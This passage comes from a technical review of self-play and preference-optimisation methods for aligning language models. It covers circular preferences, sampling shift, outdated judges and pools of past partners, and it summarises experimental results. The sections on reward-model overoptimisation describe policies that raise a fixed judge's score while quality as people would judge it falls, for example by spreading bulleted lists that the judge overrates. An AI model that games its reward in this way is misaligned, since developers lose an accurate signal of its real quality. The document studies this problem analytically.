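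The practical version also freezes the opponent. To avoid storing another model, Wang and colleagues use one checkpoint as both opponent and magnet, and replace both at the same time. The convergence proof assumes the opponent changes with every update, so it doesn't cover this shortcut. If each round of training reached its optimum, MPO would follow the rule in the third row of the earlier table, which cycles in the three-answer game. Stopping each round well short of the optimum makes the steps smaller, which could prevent the cycling. The mathematical survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that last-iterate convergence in these games requires careful, conservative updates.

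Wang and colleagues tested MPO mainly on safety, using Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and a preference model trained on existing public datasets. They split the prompts across three rounds and compared the resulting policy with one trained on the same number of prompts without self-play. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were, with lower scores meaning safer answers, and GPT-4o compared each policy with the fine-tuned starting model.

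| Model | Harm score, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harm score, HH-Harmless | Wins over the starting model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | | |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |

These are better measures of progress than a win rate against the previous checkpoint, because neither the scoring model nor the opponent changed between rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that training with a general preference model risks overfitting to the opponent, and that self-play is needed to prevent it. But the frozen magnet may explain part of the gap, since in a separate test, a run that kept the original reference throughout did clearly worse than full MPO.

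The gains don't show that MPO avoided a cycle, since nothing suggests that one would have occurred. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, and a judge that ranks answers along one dimension has no circular preferences. Four rounds of training raised a Llama-3-8B model's average score on six general-ability benchmarks from 33.16 to only 33.95, mostly in the first round.

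### When best responses don't cycle

Exact best responses can't cycle under the Bradley-Terry model, since they are the same for every partner. A weaker condition, *weak stochastic transitivity*, is also enough. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines it to mean that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The answers then form a ranking, possibly with ties. If a partner always gives one answer, an exact best response ranks at least as high as that answer, so training can't return to an answer it has improved on.

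Alternating best responses can cycle even when one answer beats all the others. If the three-answer example also includes an answer D, which people prefer to each of A, B and C 60% of the time, the Nash policy always gives D. But the best response to A is still C, which beats A 80% of the time, so the sequence C, B, A continues and never reaches D. Fictitious play would find D, because D wins 60% of the time against an even mixture of A, B and C, while each of those wins only 50% of the time.

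SPIN avoids this kind of cycle because its target is a fixed set of demonstrations, although its exact updates can overshoot that target if $\lambda$ is small.

### Evidence that human preferences are circular

Psychologists have reported circular choices by individuals since the 1960s. For groups, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) argues that if people's rankings are random enough, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real rankings are less random than that, because most people agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish.

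Much of the direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle of three low-ranked models in an early set of 33,000 conversations. The data covered 20 models, so each pair received about 170 votes on average, and chance could easily have produced the cycle. In a later analysis of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that the preferences didn't form a complete ranking, but GPT-4 beat every other selected model.

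Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether any set of Bradley-Terry scores could explain 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. The cyclic part, which no such scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result was weaker when ties counted as half a win, and no individual cycle stood out.

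Preferences can have a cyclic part in this sense without circular majorities. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time, the answers have a clear order, but Bradley-Terry scores that fit the first two figures would give 69% for the third. Best responses wouldn't cycle in this case, so Xing's result is evidence against a single score per model but only weak evidence that training would cycle.

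*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different explanation for the misfit, based on a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes. When users compared versions of one model, the log-odds of their votes were 1.37 times what the scores implied. For example, users preferred yi-large-preview to yi-large in 65% of decisive votes, while the scores implied 55%. Statistical models that allowed circular win rates predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores did.

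This finding is another reason to distrust win rates against the previous checkpoint, because successive checkpoints are usually near-copies. If the same factor of 1.37 applied to them, a score difference that gives a 60% win rate over the previous checkpoint would give only a 57% win rate between unrelated models.

Arena votes also combine many prompts, whereas the preference game depends on preferences between answers to the same prompt. Researchers have mostly used artificial data to study cycles among such answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both built cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings by changing the criterion between comparisons, for example comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. These data are a fair test of whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often people's preferences form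 one.

Measuring that would take many labels, because failing to find a cycle doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Toyoda's test assumes they are not transitive unless the data rule this out. If the three observed majorities among A, B and C are consistent and each is 60%, ruling out a violation at the usual 5% level takes just over 100 comparisons of each pair. That is more than 300 labels for three answers to one prompt, or over \$150 at \$0.50 each.

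The judge can also introduce cycles that aren't in people's preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents circular verdicts from a language model, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such patterns as a mixture of several consistent rankings. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) treats most cycles as noise, because removing them from the data improved results on several tasks. The Skywork researchers, Liu and colleagues, likewise correct or give less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model trained on human-verified labels. If most cycles come from noise in the judge, a more accurate judge would prevent more cycling than an algorithm with a better convergence proof.

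## How a change of sampling policy reduces the saving

In alternating best-response training, sampling shift causes two problems:

- The judge becomes outdated. It learned from labels on an earlier policy's answers, and the current policy answers differently.
- The training pairs become outdated. The developer sampled them with a partner that has since been replaced, so they show which answers do well against the old partner.

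The verdicts on outdated pairs can still be correct, but the comparisons matter less than they did. A developer can replace these pairs by sampling new answers and running the judge again, which takes only computing time. An outdated judge gives wrong verdicts, and correcting it usually means paying people to look at the new answers.

The earlier an outdated judge stops being useful, the fewer rounds of iterative preference learning the game can match, and the fewer labels it saves.

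### Coverage

Write $\mu_{\text{lab}}$ for the sampling policy that produced the labelled answers and $\pi_t$ for the current policy. The ratio of their probabilities shows how much more common an answer has become:

$$w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\mu_{\text{lab}}(y \mid x)}$$

Coverage is good if this ratio is moderate for every answer the current policy gives. If the ratio never exceeds $C$, and the two answers in each pair are independent samples, no pair is more than $C^2$ times as common now as it was among the labelled pairs. The judge's average error on current pairs is therefore at most $C^2$ times its average error on labelled ones.

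Suppose 1% of the labelled answers are in a certain style, such as long bulleted lists, and later 50% are. The ratio is 50 for answers in this style and about 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the judge also picks the wrong answer in 30% of pairs that contain the style and 5% of other pairs.

| | Labelled answers | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the style | 1% | 50% |
| Pairs with at least one such answer | 2% | 75% |
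| Errors on those pairs, as a share of all pairs | 0.6% | 22.5% |
| Errors on other pairs, as a share of all pairs | 4.9% | 1.25% |
| Overall error | 5.5% | 23.8% |

The judge's error rate more than quadruples even though the judge hasn't changed. Measured on a test set held back from the original labels, the error rate would still be 5.5%. The bound is uninformative here because 2,500 times 5.5% is far above 100%. The earlier guarantee doesn't apply either, because it requires a small error on *every* pair and 5.5% is only an average.

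The judge's errors may cause the style to spread, though the example presents the spread as a coincidence. If the judge overestimates the win probability of responses with bulleted lists, a learner trained towards a best response will produce more of them.

### Training against a fixed judge

Researchers call the result *overoptimisation*. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score. Quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then often falls. A developer who watches only the reward model's score can't tell when quality starts to fall.

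More labels of the old kind can only partly prevent this. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical bound that separates the reward model's error in fitting its training data from the error caused by the mismatch between those data and the policy's answers. Extra labels can reduce the fitting error, but reducing the mismatch requires labels on answers closer to the current policy's. The paper doesn't give a way to divide a labelling budget between the two.

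Some methods, such as Adversarial Preference Optimization and Mutual-Taught, try to adapt the judge without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so that its scores can reflect how the policy is changing. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own answers, using the reward model's existing scores to sort them into good and bad examples. Neither the activations nor the scores include a person's opinion of the new answers.

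A fixed judge doesn't always fail, however. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained on a judge's estimates of the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the judge had not seen. The judge's calibration error was about 7 percentage points, half that of a more conventional judge built on the same model, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. These tasks had right answers, so the standard for a good answer didn't change with the policy. It is less clear whether a judge could predict people's preferences in style or tone for answers they had never seen.

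### Pairs from an earlier partner

Even with a perfect judge, the training pairs can be out of date. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of language models that take turns adding to a shared conversation. To save computing time, a developer might record conversations at the start of a training stage and use them to update each model in turn. But once the first model has changed, the second trains on conversations the team would no longer produce.

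Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the team improves in a stage. The bound subtracts a penalty for changes in the conversations. If every update may move a model by the same limited amount, and a single update costs one unit of penalty, the total for $n$ models is:

$$\underbrace{\frac{n(n+1)}{2}}_{\text{old conversations}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{n}_{\text{new conversations before each update}}$$

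For a team of eight, that is 36 units compared with 8. Alternating best-response training usually involves two players, for which it is 3 compared with 2, so reusing old data weakens the guarantee much less.

In experiments on reasoning tasks with three 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 71.1% with old conversations and 88.1% with new ones sampled before each update. Sampling new conversations after every second update gave 79.3%. Sampling before each update used only about 11% more tokens.

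Accuracy depended on limiting how far each update could move a model, as well as on new data. When Xie and colleagues removed that limit but kept the new conversations, accuracy fell to 68.3%. Without the limit, one player can change a great deal in a single turn, and the other then has to adapt to a very different partner, however recent its data are.

These models were teammates, and a program could check their answers, so new conversations needed no human labels. A game with an automatic judge can also refresh its pairs without human labels, although the judge may be less accurate on the new pairs. If people label the pairs directly, every refresh requires more labelling.

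### How sampling changes the best answer

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of sampling policy can change which answer training favours, even if every preference probability is exact. The paper analyses IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. If both answers in each pair come from a sampling policy $\mu$, the exact solution is the penalised best response to $\mu$ as a frozen partner. If the pairs are a round old, the policy therefore learns to beat the previous round's partner.

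Their proof that this can reverse a ranking uses preferences like these. People prefer A to each of B, C and D 55% of the time, and they prefer B to C, B to D and C to D 95% of the time. The preferences aren't circular. The table gives each answer's win probability when 97% of the sampled answers are of one kind and each of the other three kinds makes up 1%.

| Most common sampled answer | A | B | C | D | A's rank |
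|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 55% | 51% | 7% | 6% | 1st |
| C | 55% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 2nd |
| D | 55% | 94% | 93% | 49% | 3rd |

A narrowly beats every other answer, but B and C beat weak answers by a wide margin, so B and C look better than A when most of the sampled answers are weak. With a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 0.1$ and samples that are mostly D, the trained policy gives A only 1% of the time.

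For any fixed sampling policy $\mu$, Chen, He and colleagues construct a case in which one answer beats all the others but IPO ranks another above it. A choice of $\mu$ that depends on people's preferences can always make IPO rank such a winner first, for example by sampling the winner most of the time. Better partners therefore tend to help, but the developer doesn't know the winner in advance. For some preferences without cycles, no sampling policy makes IPO rank all the answers correctly.

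The reversal can't happen if preferences satisfy *strong transitivity*. This condition requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, people prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. The example violates it because people prefer B to C 95% of the time but A to C only 55%. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy strong transitivity, so a developer with an ordinary reward model gets the same ranking from any sampling policy, as long as the model's scores stay the same.

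The sampling policy still affects how strongly the trained policy favours the top answer. Suppose three answers have Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −5. Nearly everyone prefers either of the first two to the third, so comparisons with the third provide little information about which of the two is better. If the samples contain all three equally often, a policy trained with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$ chooses the first answer over the second 83% of the time. If the third answer disappears from the samples, that rises to 91%. So as a policy stops giving bad answers, training can make it less varied even if the preferences and penalty stay the same. Chen, He and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences in which a few good answers compete and a long tail of bad ones loses to all of them.

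### Cycles and collapse over many rounds

They then let the trained policy influence the next round through two settings:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\, \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_0$$

- $\alpha$ controls the reference policy. At 0 it never changes, and at 1 it is always the latest policy.
- $\lambda$ is the share of sampled answers that come from the latest policy. The rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an early checkpoint.

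DNO and SPPO, in their theoretical forms, set both to 1.

For a three-answer cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + a$, and with an even reference and fixed source, the even mixture is an unstable resting point if:

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

A policy that starts close to the even mixture then moves away from it and keeps circling it. A separate theorem, which holds for any preferences, gives a stricter condition under which training settles from every starting point. The table applies both conditions to the earlier cycle, where each majority is 80%.

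| Reference setting $\alpha$ | Share from latest policy $\lambda$ | Small departures die out if $\beta$ is above | Training settles from any start if $\beta$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 100% | no value | no guarantee |

Taking half the answers from an old source halves the penalty needed for stability. This complicates the usual advice to train on the latest policy's answers. Recent samples keep the pairs relevant, but when preferences are circular, they also make each policy update a response to the previous one.

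When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy can collapse onto one answer. Suppose there are only two answers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the original reference policy gives them equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$. Each round then adds 1 to A's log-odds. If the reference always follows the policy, nothing offsets these additions, so A's share rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and towards 100%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it levels off at 88%, and with a fixed reference it stays at 73%.

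The Nash policy for these preferences also gives A every time, so collapse is a failure only if the developer wants the policy to keep some variety.

Collapse is more serious if the judge is wrong, because a small error can accumulate over many rounds. Suppose an outdated judge predicts that people prefer B 52% of the time. If the reference is reset to the current policy each round, the policy gives B 88% of the time after 10 rounds and 98% after 20. With a fixed reference, B's share never exceeds 55%.

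For their experiments, Chen, He and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. They took four answers to a prompt and, for each pair, compared the ratings on a randomly chosen quality. After filtering, they had 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. They calculated the policy's path over 3,000 rounds. Larger values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ produced wider swings on average in the sets with cycles and more concentrated policies in the strongly transitive sets.

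The swings varied a lot between cyclic sets, as the theory predicts. But these cycles, like those built from UltraFeedback's ratings, come from changing which quality is judged between comparisons, so 118 is not an estimate of how common cycles are. The researchers didn't train a language model, and the smaller steps of real training could prevent both problems.

### When the answers become too similar

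A policy that concentrates on fewer answers also gives the judge more pairs of nearly identical answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM, the small judge used in SPPO, is overconfident on such pairs. PairRM often predicted a clear winner even when a separate model rated the two answers' similarity in meaning above 0.9, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

SPPO takes these predictions literally. If PairRM gives an answer a 90% chance of winning and $\beta$ is 0.001, the loss sets a target of 400 for that answer's log ratio, whether its rival is gibberish or a close paraphrase. S-SPPO moves the win probability towards one half as the similarity $s$ increases:

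$$P_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - s)\big(P_{\text{old}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With a similarity of 0.95, a prediction of 90% becomes 52%, and the target falls from 400 to 20. Chen, Zhu and colleagues worried that this weaker signal would let the model's internal representations of the two answers merge, so they added a second term to the loss to keep them apart.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds.

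| Round | SPPO, MT-Bench | S-SPPO, MT-Bench | SPPO, Arena-Hard | S-SPPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.01 | 8.03 | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 7.97 | 8.21 | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| 3 | 7.93 | 8.22 | 29.8% | 31.5% |

SPPO's Arena-Hard score fell by only 1.2 points, or about six prompts out of 500, though Chen, Zhu and colleagues call this a severe collapse. Its AlpacaEval score kept rising over the same rounds, as did its Arena-Hard score when training started from Mistral-7B. S-SPPO's final AlpacaEval score was 47.5%, against 44.8% for SPPO. Adjusting only the win probabilities gave 46.2%, so that adjustment seems to provide about half of a modest gain.

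The adjustment can also weaken important labels. A model that measures similarity may score "this medicine is safe with alcohol" and "this medicine is not safe with alcohol" as close because their wording is similar. S-SPPO would then weaken the label on this pair, even though people could tell which sentence is right. Their labels on two true paraphrases, by contrast, would be close to random.

### Answers that self-play never samples

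Nobody can label an answer that never appears. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that this can defeat self-play even if every comparison is correct. They studied INPO, the iterative Nash method that keeps its original reference policy, and constructed a case in which it almost certainly fails unless it draws enough samples. With $n$ samples a round for $T$ rounds, INPO stays at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if:

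$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

For a 95% chance of failure, halving the KL penalty $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the limit from about 3,400 samples to about 900 million, a factor of more than 250,000.

A weaker penalty can require so many more samples because the equilibrium may then favour answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose people always prefer answer Z to any other, but the reference policy gives Z only once in 268,000 answers. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is weak enough that the equilibrium gives Z almost every time. But self-play starts from the reference policy and compares only the answers it samples, so it gets no comparisons favouring Z until it happens to sample Z. With a stronger penalty, the equilibrium would rarely give Z, so missing it would matter less.

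Nan and colleagues propose ENPO, which adds a third policy, the *explorer*, whose purpose is to find gaps in the data. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample pairs with one answer from an earlier policy and the other from the explorer, and add them to all the pairs collected so far.
2. Estimate how often each collected answer beats the current policy, by comparing it with new answers from that policy.
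3. Train the policy towards answers that do well in these comparisons. An extra term raises the probability of its own recent answers, which keeps the update small.
4. Choose a new explorer. It should produce answers on which the new policy could differ most from some alternative policy that the collected pairs haven't ruled out.

If a policy that often gives Z is among the candidates, the fourth step can select it long before ordinary sampling would produce Z. The resulting guarantee has no exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. It still requires a finite set of candidate policies that contains the exact update for nearly every policy that training might reach. It also depends on a coefficient that measures how well earlier comparisons predict errors on later ones.

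The number of comparisons is still large. In the version that Nan and colleagues analyse, round $t$ compares each of up to $t(t+1)$ collected answers with $t$ new ones. That is about 3,400 comparisons over 10 rounds and 26 million over 100. If people made them at \$0.50 each, 10 rounds would cost \$1,700 and 100 rounds nearly \$13 million.

For language models, they replaced the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute, and called the result DENPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge, and ran each setting three times. The table shows average scores for increasing step sizes, with the penalty also reduced from the third row on. Before this training, the model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

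| Step size, relative to the default | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

DENPO is clearly more stable with large steps. When each method uses its best setting, DENPO leads by about 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4 on Arena-Hard. The comparison changes the exploration, the extra training term and how pairs are chosen all at once, so it doesn't show that finding rare answers produced the gain.

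INPO's results also suggest that ordinary prompts are far from the worst case. These runs set $\beta$ to 0.0025 or less, where the formula would allow failure even after more samples than anyone could draw. Yet INPO with the default step size gained 17 points on AlpacaEval 2.

Exploration also makes it harder for a fixed judge to compare answers correctly. The guarantee assumes that every comparison reflects true preferences, but the explorer looks for unfamiliar answers, which the judge's labels often cover worst. The policy may therefore run into the judge's errors sooner. A developer has to collect more human labels to learn whether people like the new answers.

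### What new labels correct

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much it helps to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, this model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model, which in the main runs was 100 times smaller than the labelling model, and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy.

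After one round of labels, the simulated labeller's score for the policy rose at first. Once training had moved the policy a KL distance of about 200 from its starting point, the score fell sharply and became negative. With four rounds of labels, the score stayed positive even at large distances.

Some of that improvement comes from having more labels, since the best runs trained the last reward model on all the pairs collected so far. But other runs discarded the old labels and trained it on only the newest 1,000 pairs, no more than in the first round, and still avoided the collapse. This is good evidence that labels on recent answers are more useful than the same number of old ones, although this version had only four runs, while the others had eight.

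Updating the reward model didn't solve the problem completely. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and in every round the reward model's scores began to diverge from the simulated labeller's again as the policy moved away from the newly labelled answers.

The starting point for each round of policy training also mattered. The best runs restarted each round from the supervised fine-tuned model and trained it against the improved judge. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. SPIN, DNO and SPPO all continue from the latest checkpoint. If the same result holds for them, a developer who buys new labels after noticing a problem may also have to discard the policy. The models in this experiment were very small and the KL penalty was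 weak, so larger models may recover more easily.

Iterative preference learning shares most of the problems in this section. Its judge becomes outdated within each round, and any labelled pairs it trains on directly come from the policy at the start of the round. Chen, He and colleagues' results on cycles and collapse assume correct preferences, so they apply even when people label new pairs every round. People also can't label a good answer that the policy never samples.

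New labels do correct the judge's error on answers that have become common. In the bulleted-list example, 20,000 labels on the original answers include only about 400 pairs with that style, while the same number on the later answers would include 15,000. To get that many from the original policy, a developer would have to buy about 754,000 labels, which would cost \$377,000 instead of \$10,000.

Buying labels each round also limits how far the judge has to generalise. Suppose the style grows from 1% to 7% of answers in one round and to 50% in the next. At the end of the first round, the original judge's error is 8.4%. New labels bought then would include about 2,700 pairs with the style, so the judge could learn about it before it became dominant. In a game with a fixed judge, the judge would still have only the original 400 such pairs when the style reached 50%. If the game bought 20,000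 new labels every round, as iterative preference learning does, it would have the same protection but would no longer save any labels per round.

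## Corrections for sampling shift and the labels they cost

Correcting for sampling shift can cost less than buying a full set of new labels every round. Training against a pool of past partners or for the worst case needs no new labels, but neither method adds information about what people think of the new answers. Getting that information requires new labels, which a developer can concentrate on pairs where judges disagree or buy only every few rounds.

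### A pool of past partners

A learner that trains only against the latest checkpoint can lose its ability to beat earlier ones. Training against a pool that includes older checkpoints makes this less likely. This is a less compute-intensive version of fictitious play, in which a learner responds to the average of all past policies.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, added a pool to SPIN. Their method, TPAW, trains on answers from the last three checkpoints and also uses all three as reference policies. Write $r_j(u) = \lambda\log\big(\pi_\theta(u \mid x)/\pi_j(u \mid x)\big)$ for an answer's log ratio against checkpoint $j$, multiplied by $\lambda$. With $y$ as the demonstration and $y'$ as a checkpoint's answer, the loss is:

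$$L_{\text{TPAW}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j b_j \log\sigma\big(a_j\, r_j(y) - r_j(y')\big)\Big]$$

- $a_j$ is 6 if the demonstration is no more likely now than it was under checkpoint $j$, and 1 otherwise. This counters SPIN's tendency to make both answers less likely.
- $b_j$ gives more weight to the checkpoints for which the gap between the two answers is smallest. For gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 42%, 33% and 25%.

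On Llama-3.1-8B, TPAW raised the average score on the six leaderboard tests from 63.9 to 66.1 in three rounds, while SPIN reached at most 64.9. On a smaller Qwen model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 57.8 and 57.6. Li and colleagues also measured how much the pool of checkpoints contributed on grade-school maths problems. After four rounds, accuracy was 56.9% for the full method, 55.7% without the pool and 54.6% for SPIN. The gain from the pool is smaller than the standard error of a single score on this test, which is about 1.4 points. Pools of two or four checkpoints did slightly worse than a pool of three, and the researchers suspect that a larger pool brings in weak early checkpoints.

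A pool this small can slow a cycle without stopping it. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, where each majority is 80%, suppose the partner is an equal mixture of the last three policies, and the learner computes exact best responses, keeping its previous answer when two tie. Starting from A, the learner gives C for three rounds, B for three and A for three, then repeats. Another policy always beats the newest one 80% of the time.

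In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used pools of old checkpoints to train two models, one playing a car salesperson on the phone and the other playing the customer. Both train on the same conversations but have separate rewards. In 70% of iterations each faces the other's current version, and in the rest one of them faces an old checkpoint. The customer also updates half as often as the salesperson. When Wang and colleagues removed the pool and the slower updates together, the salesperson's reward collapsed after about 25 iterations. Because they removed both at once, the pool's own effect is unknown.

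They tested the salesperson on 500 customer profiles played by GPT-5.5, which had no part in training, and counted a success if at least one of three calls ended with the customer agreeing to further contact.

| Training partner | Success |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 62.8% |
| Frozen fine-tuned customer | 78.8% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% |
| Pool of three frozen models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% |
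| Customer that trains too, with pools of old checkpoints | 89.6% |

Training against the pool of three unrelated models barely improved the policy over its starting point, so variety alone wasn't enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the policy learned from one partner interfered with what it learned from the others. A pool of old checkpoints may avoid this because its members are similar.

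Neither method used new preference labels. TPAW has no judge and, like SPIN, can improve a model only as far as its demonstrations allow. In the sales task, DeepSeek V4 Pro supplied the rewards, and the researchers did not assess its biases. A pool of past partners can't correct a judge that overrates bulleted lists, because answers with lists would beat past partners as easily as they beat the current one.

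### Training for the worst case

Robust optimization keeps the existing labels but trains the policy for the least favourable mixture of them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, start from the standard form of this idea:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\; D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\,\le\,\rho}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big]$$

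Here $P$ is the distribution of the training examples, $\ell_\theta(z)$ is the policy's loss on example $z$, and $\rho$ limits how far the worst-case distribution $Q$ can be from $P$. $Q$ weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a larger $\rho$. If two equally common examples have losses of 0.31 and 1.31, the second gets 73% of their combined weight with $\lambda = 1$ and 56% with $\lambda = 4$.

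The examples that gain weight may be neglected cases that will matter later, but they may also be mislabelled, since wrong labels tend to produce high losses too. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a classifier to estimate how closely each answer resembles the ones people preferred, and use its estimates to give less weight to examples that look unreliable. They call the combination DoRA.

They tested three losses that learn from lists of four answers, two from the original dataset and two from another language model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a trained Mistral-7B model's answers to the dataset's preferred answers.

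| Loss and task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| List version of DPO, dialogue | 75.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| List version of DPO, summaries | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0% | 52.8% | 72.0% |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8% | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% |

Worst-case training alone gained a point or less in three cases and lost 8 to 17 points in the others. Those are large losses to accept for protection against a shift that may never happen. The classifier's weights recovered most or all of the loss, and on dialogue with LIRE, they reached 80.8% without any worst-case training.

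The method needs no new labels, because the classifier learns from the labels already in the dataset. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-play, because it used a fixed dataset that mixed human-preferred and synthetic answers, whereas the policy's answers keep changing in a game. Zhu and colleagues leave self-play to future work.

Reweighting also can't prepare the policy for a style that nobody has labelled, because the worst-case distribution can only contain examples already in the dataset. It can cover a rare style, but only if the limit $\rho$ is large. In the earlier bulleted-list example, pairs with the style grew from 2% to 75% of the total, and covering that shift would require a $\rho$ of about 2.4. At that limit, any other 2% of the pairs could instead grow to 75%, including a 2% made up entirely of wrong labels. As with SSAPO's worst-case opponent, the developer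 has no good way to choose the limit.

### Labelling where judges disagree

If people have to label new answers, the most useful pairs may be those the judge gets wrong. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained two policies to look for such pairs. Their judge is an ensemble of five preference models, each trained on different prompts. The models should make similar predictions on familiar answers and different ones on answers the labels don't cover, so the variance of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty.

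The two policies are a leader and a follower, as in Stackelberg learning. Without the KL penalties, their game is:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\omega}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \omega(y)}\big[\text{Var}(x, y, y')\big]$$

The follower $\omega$ is rewarded for pairs on which the five models disagree, and the leader $\pi$ is rewarded for answers that make such disagreement hard to produce. Both players update at the same time, but the follower learns faster. ENPO's explorer instead relies on disagreement between candidate policies.

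Disagreement was a moderately good sign of error. On 37,614 held-out pairs, the ensemble's average prediction was wrong 24.3% of the time overall and 40.6% on the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. The method misses errors that all five models share, and such errors are likely if the models learned from labels with the same bias.

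Formenti and colleagues then compared pairs from the trained policies with pairs from the untrained reference policies. They flagged any pair whose variance reached the cutoff for the top tenth of reference pairs. Training raised the share of flagged pairs from 10.0% to 33.7%. The share of pairs that were both flagged and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

These figures are errors per pair generated, and generating pairs takes only computing time. A developer who pays for labels needs to know how many errors are found per label, and the game did worse on that measure.

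| Pairs sent for labelling | Errors found per 100 labels |
|---|---|
| All pairs from the reference policies | 34 |
| Flagged pairs from the reference policies | about 44 |
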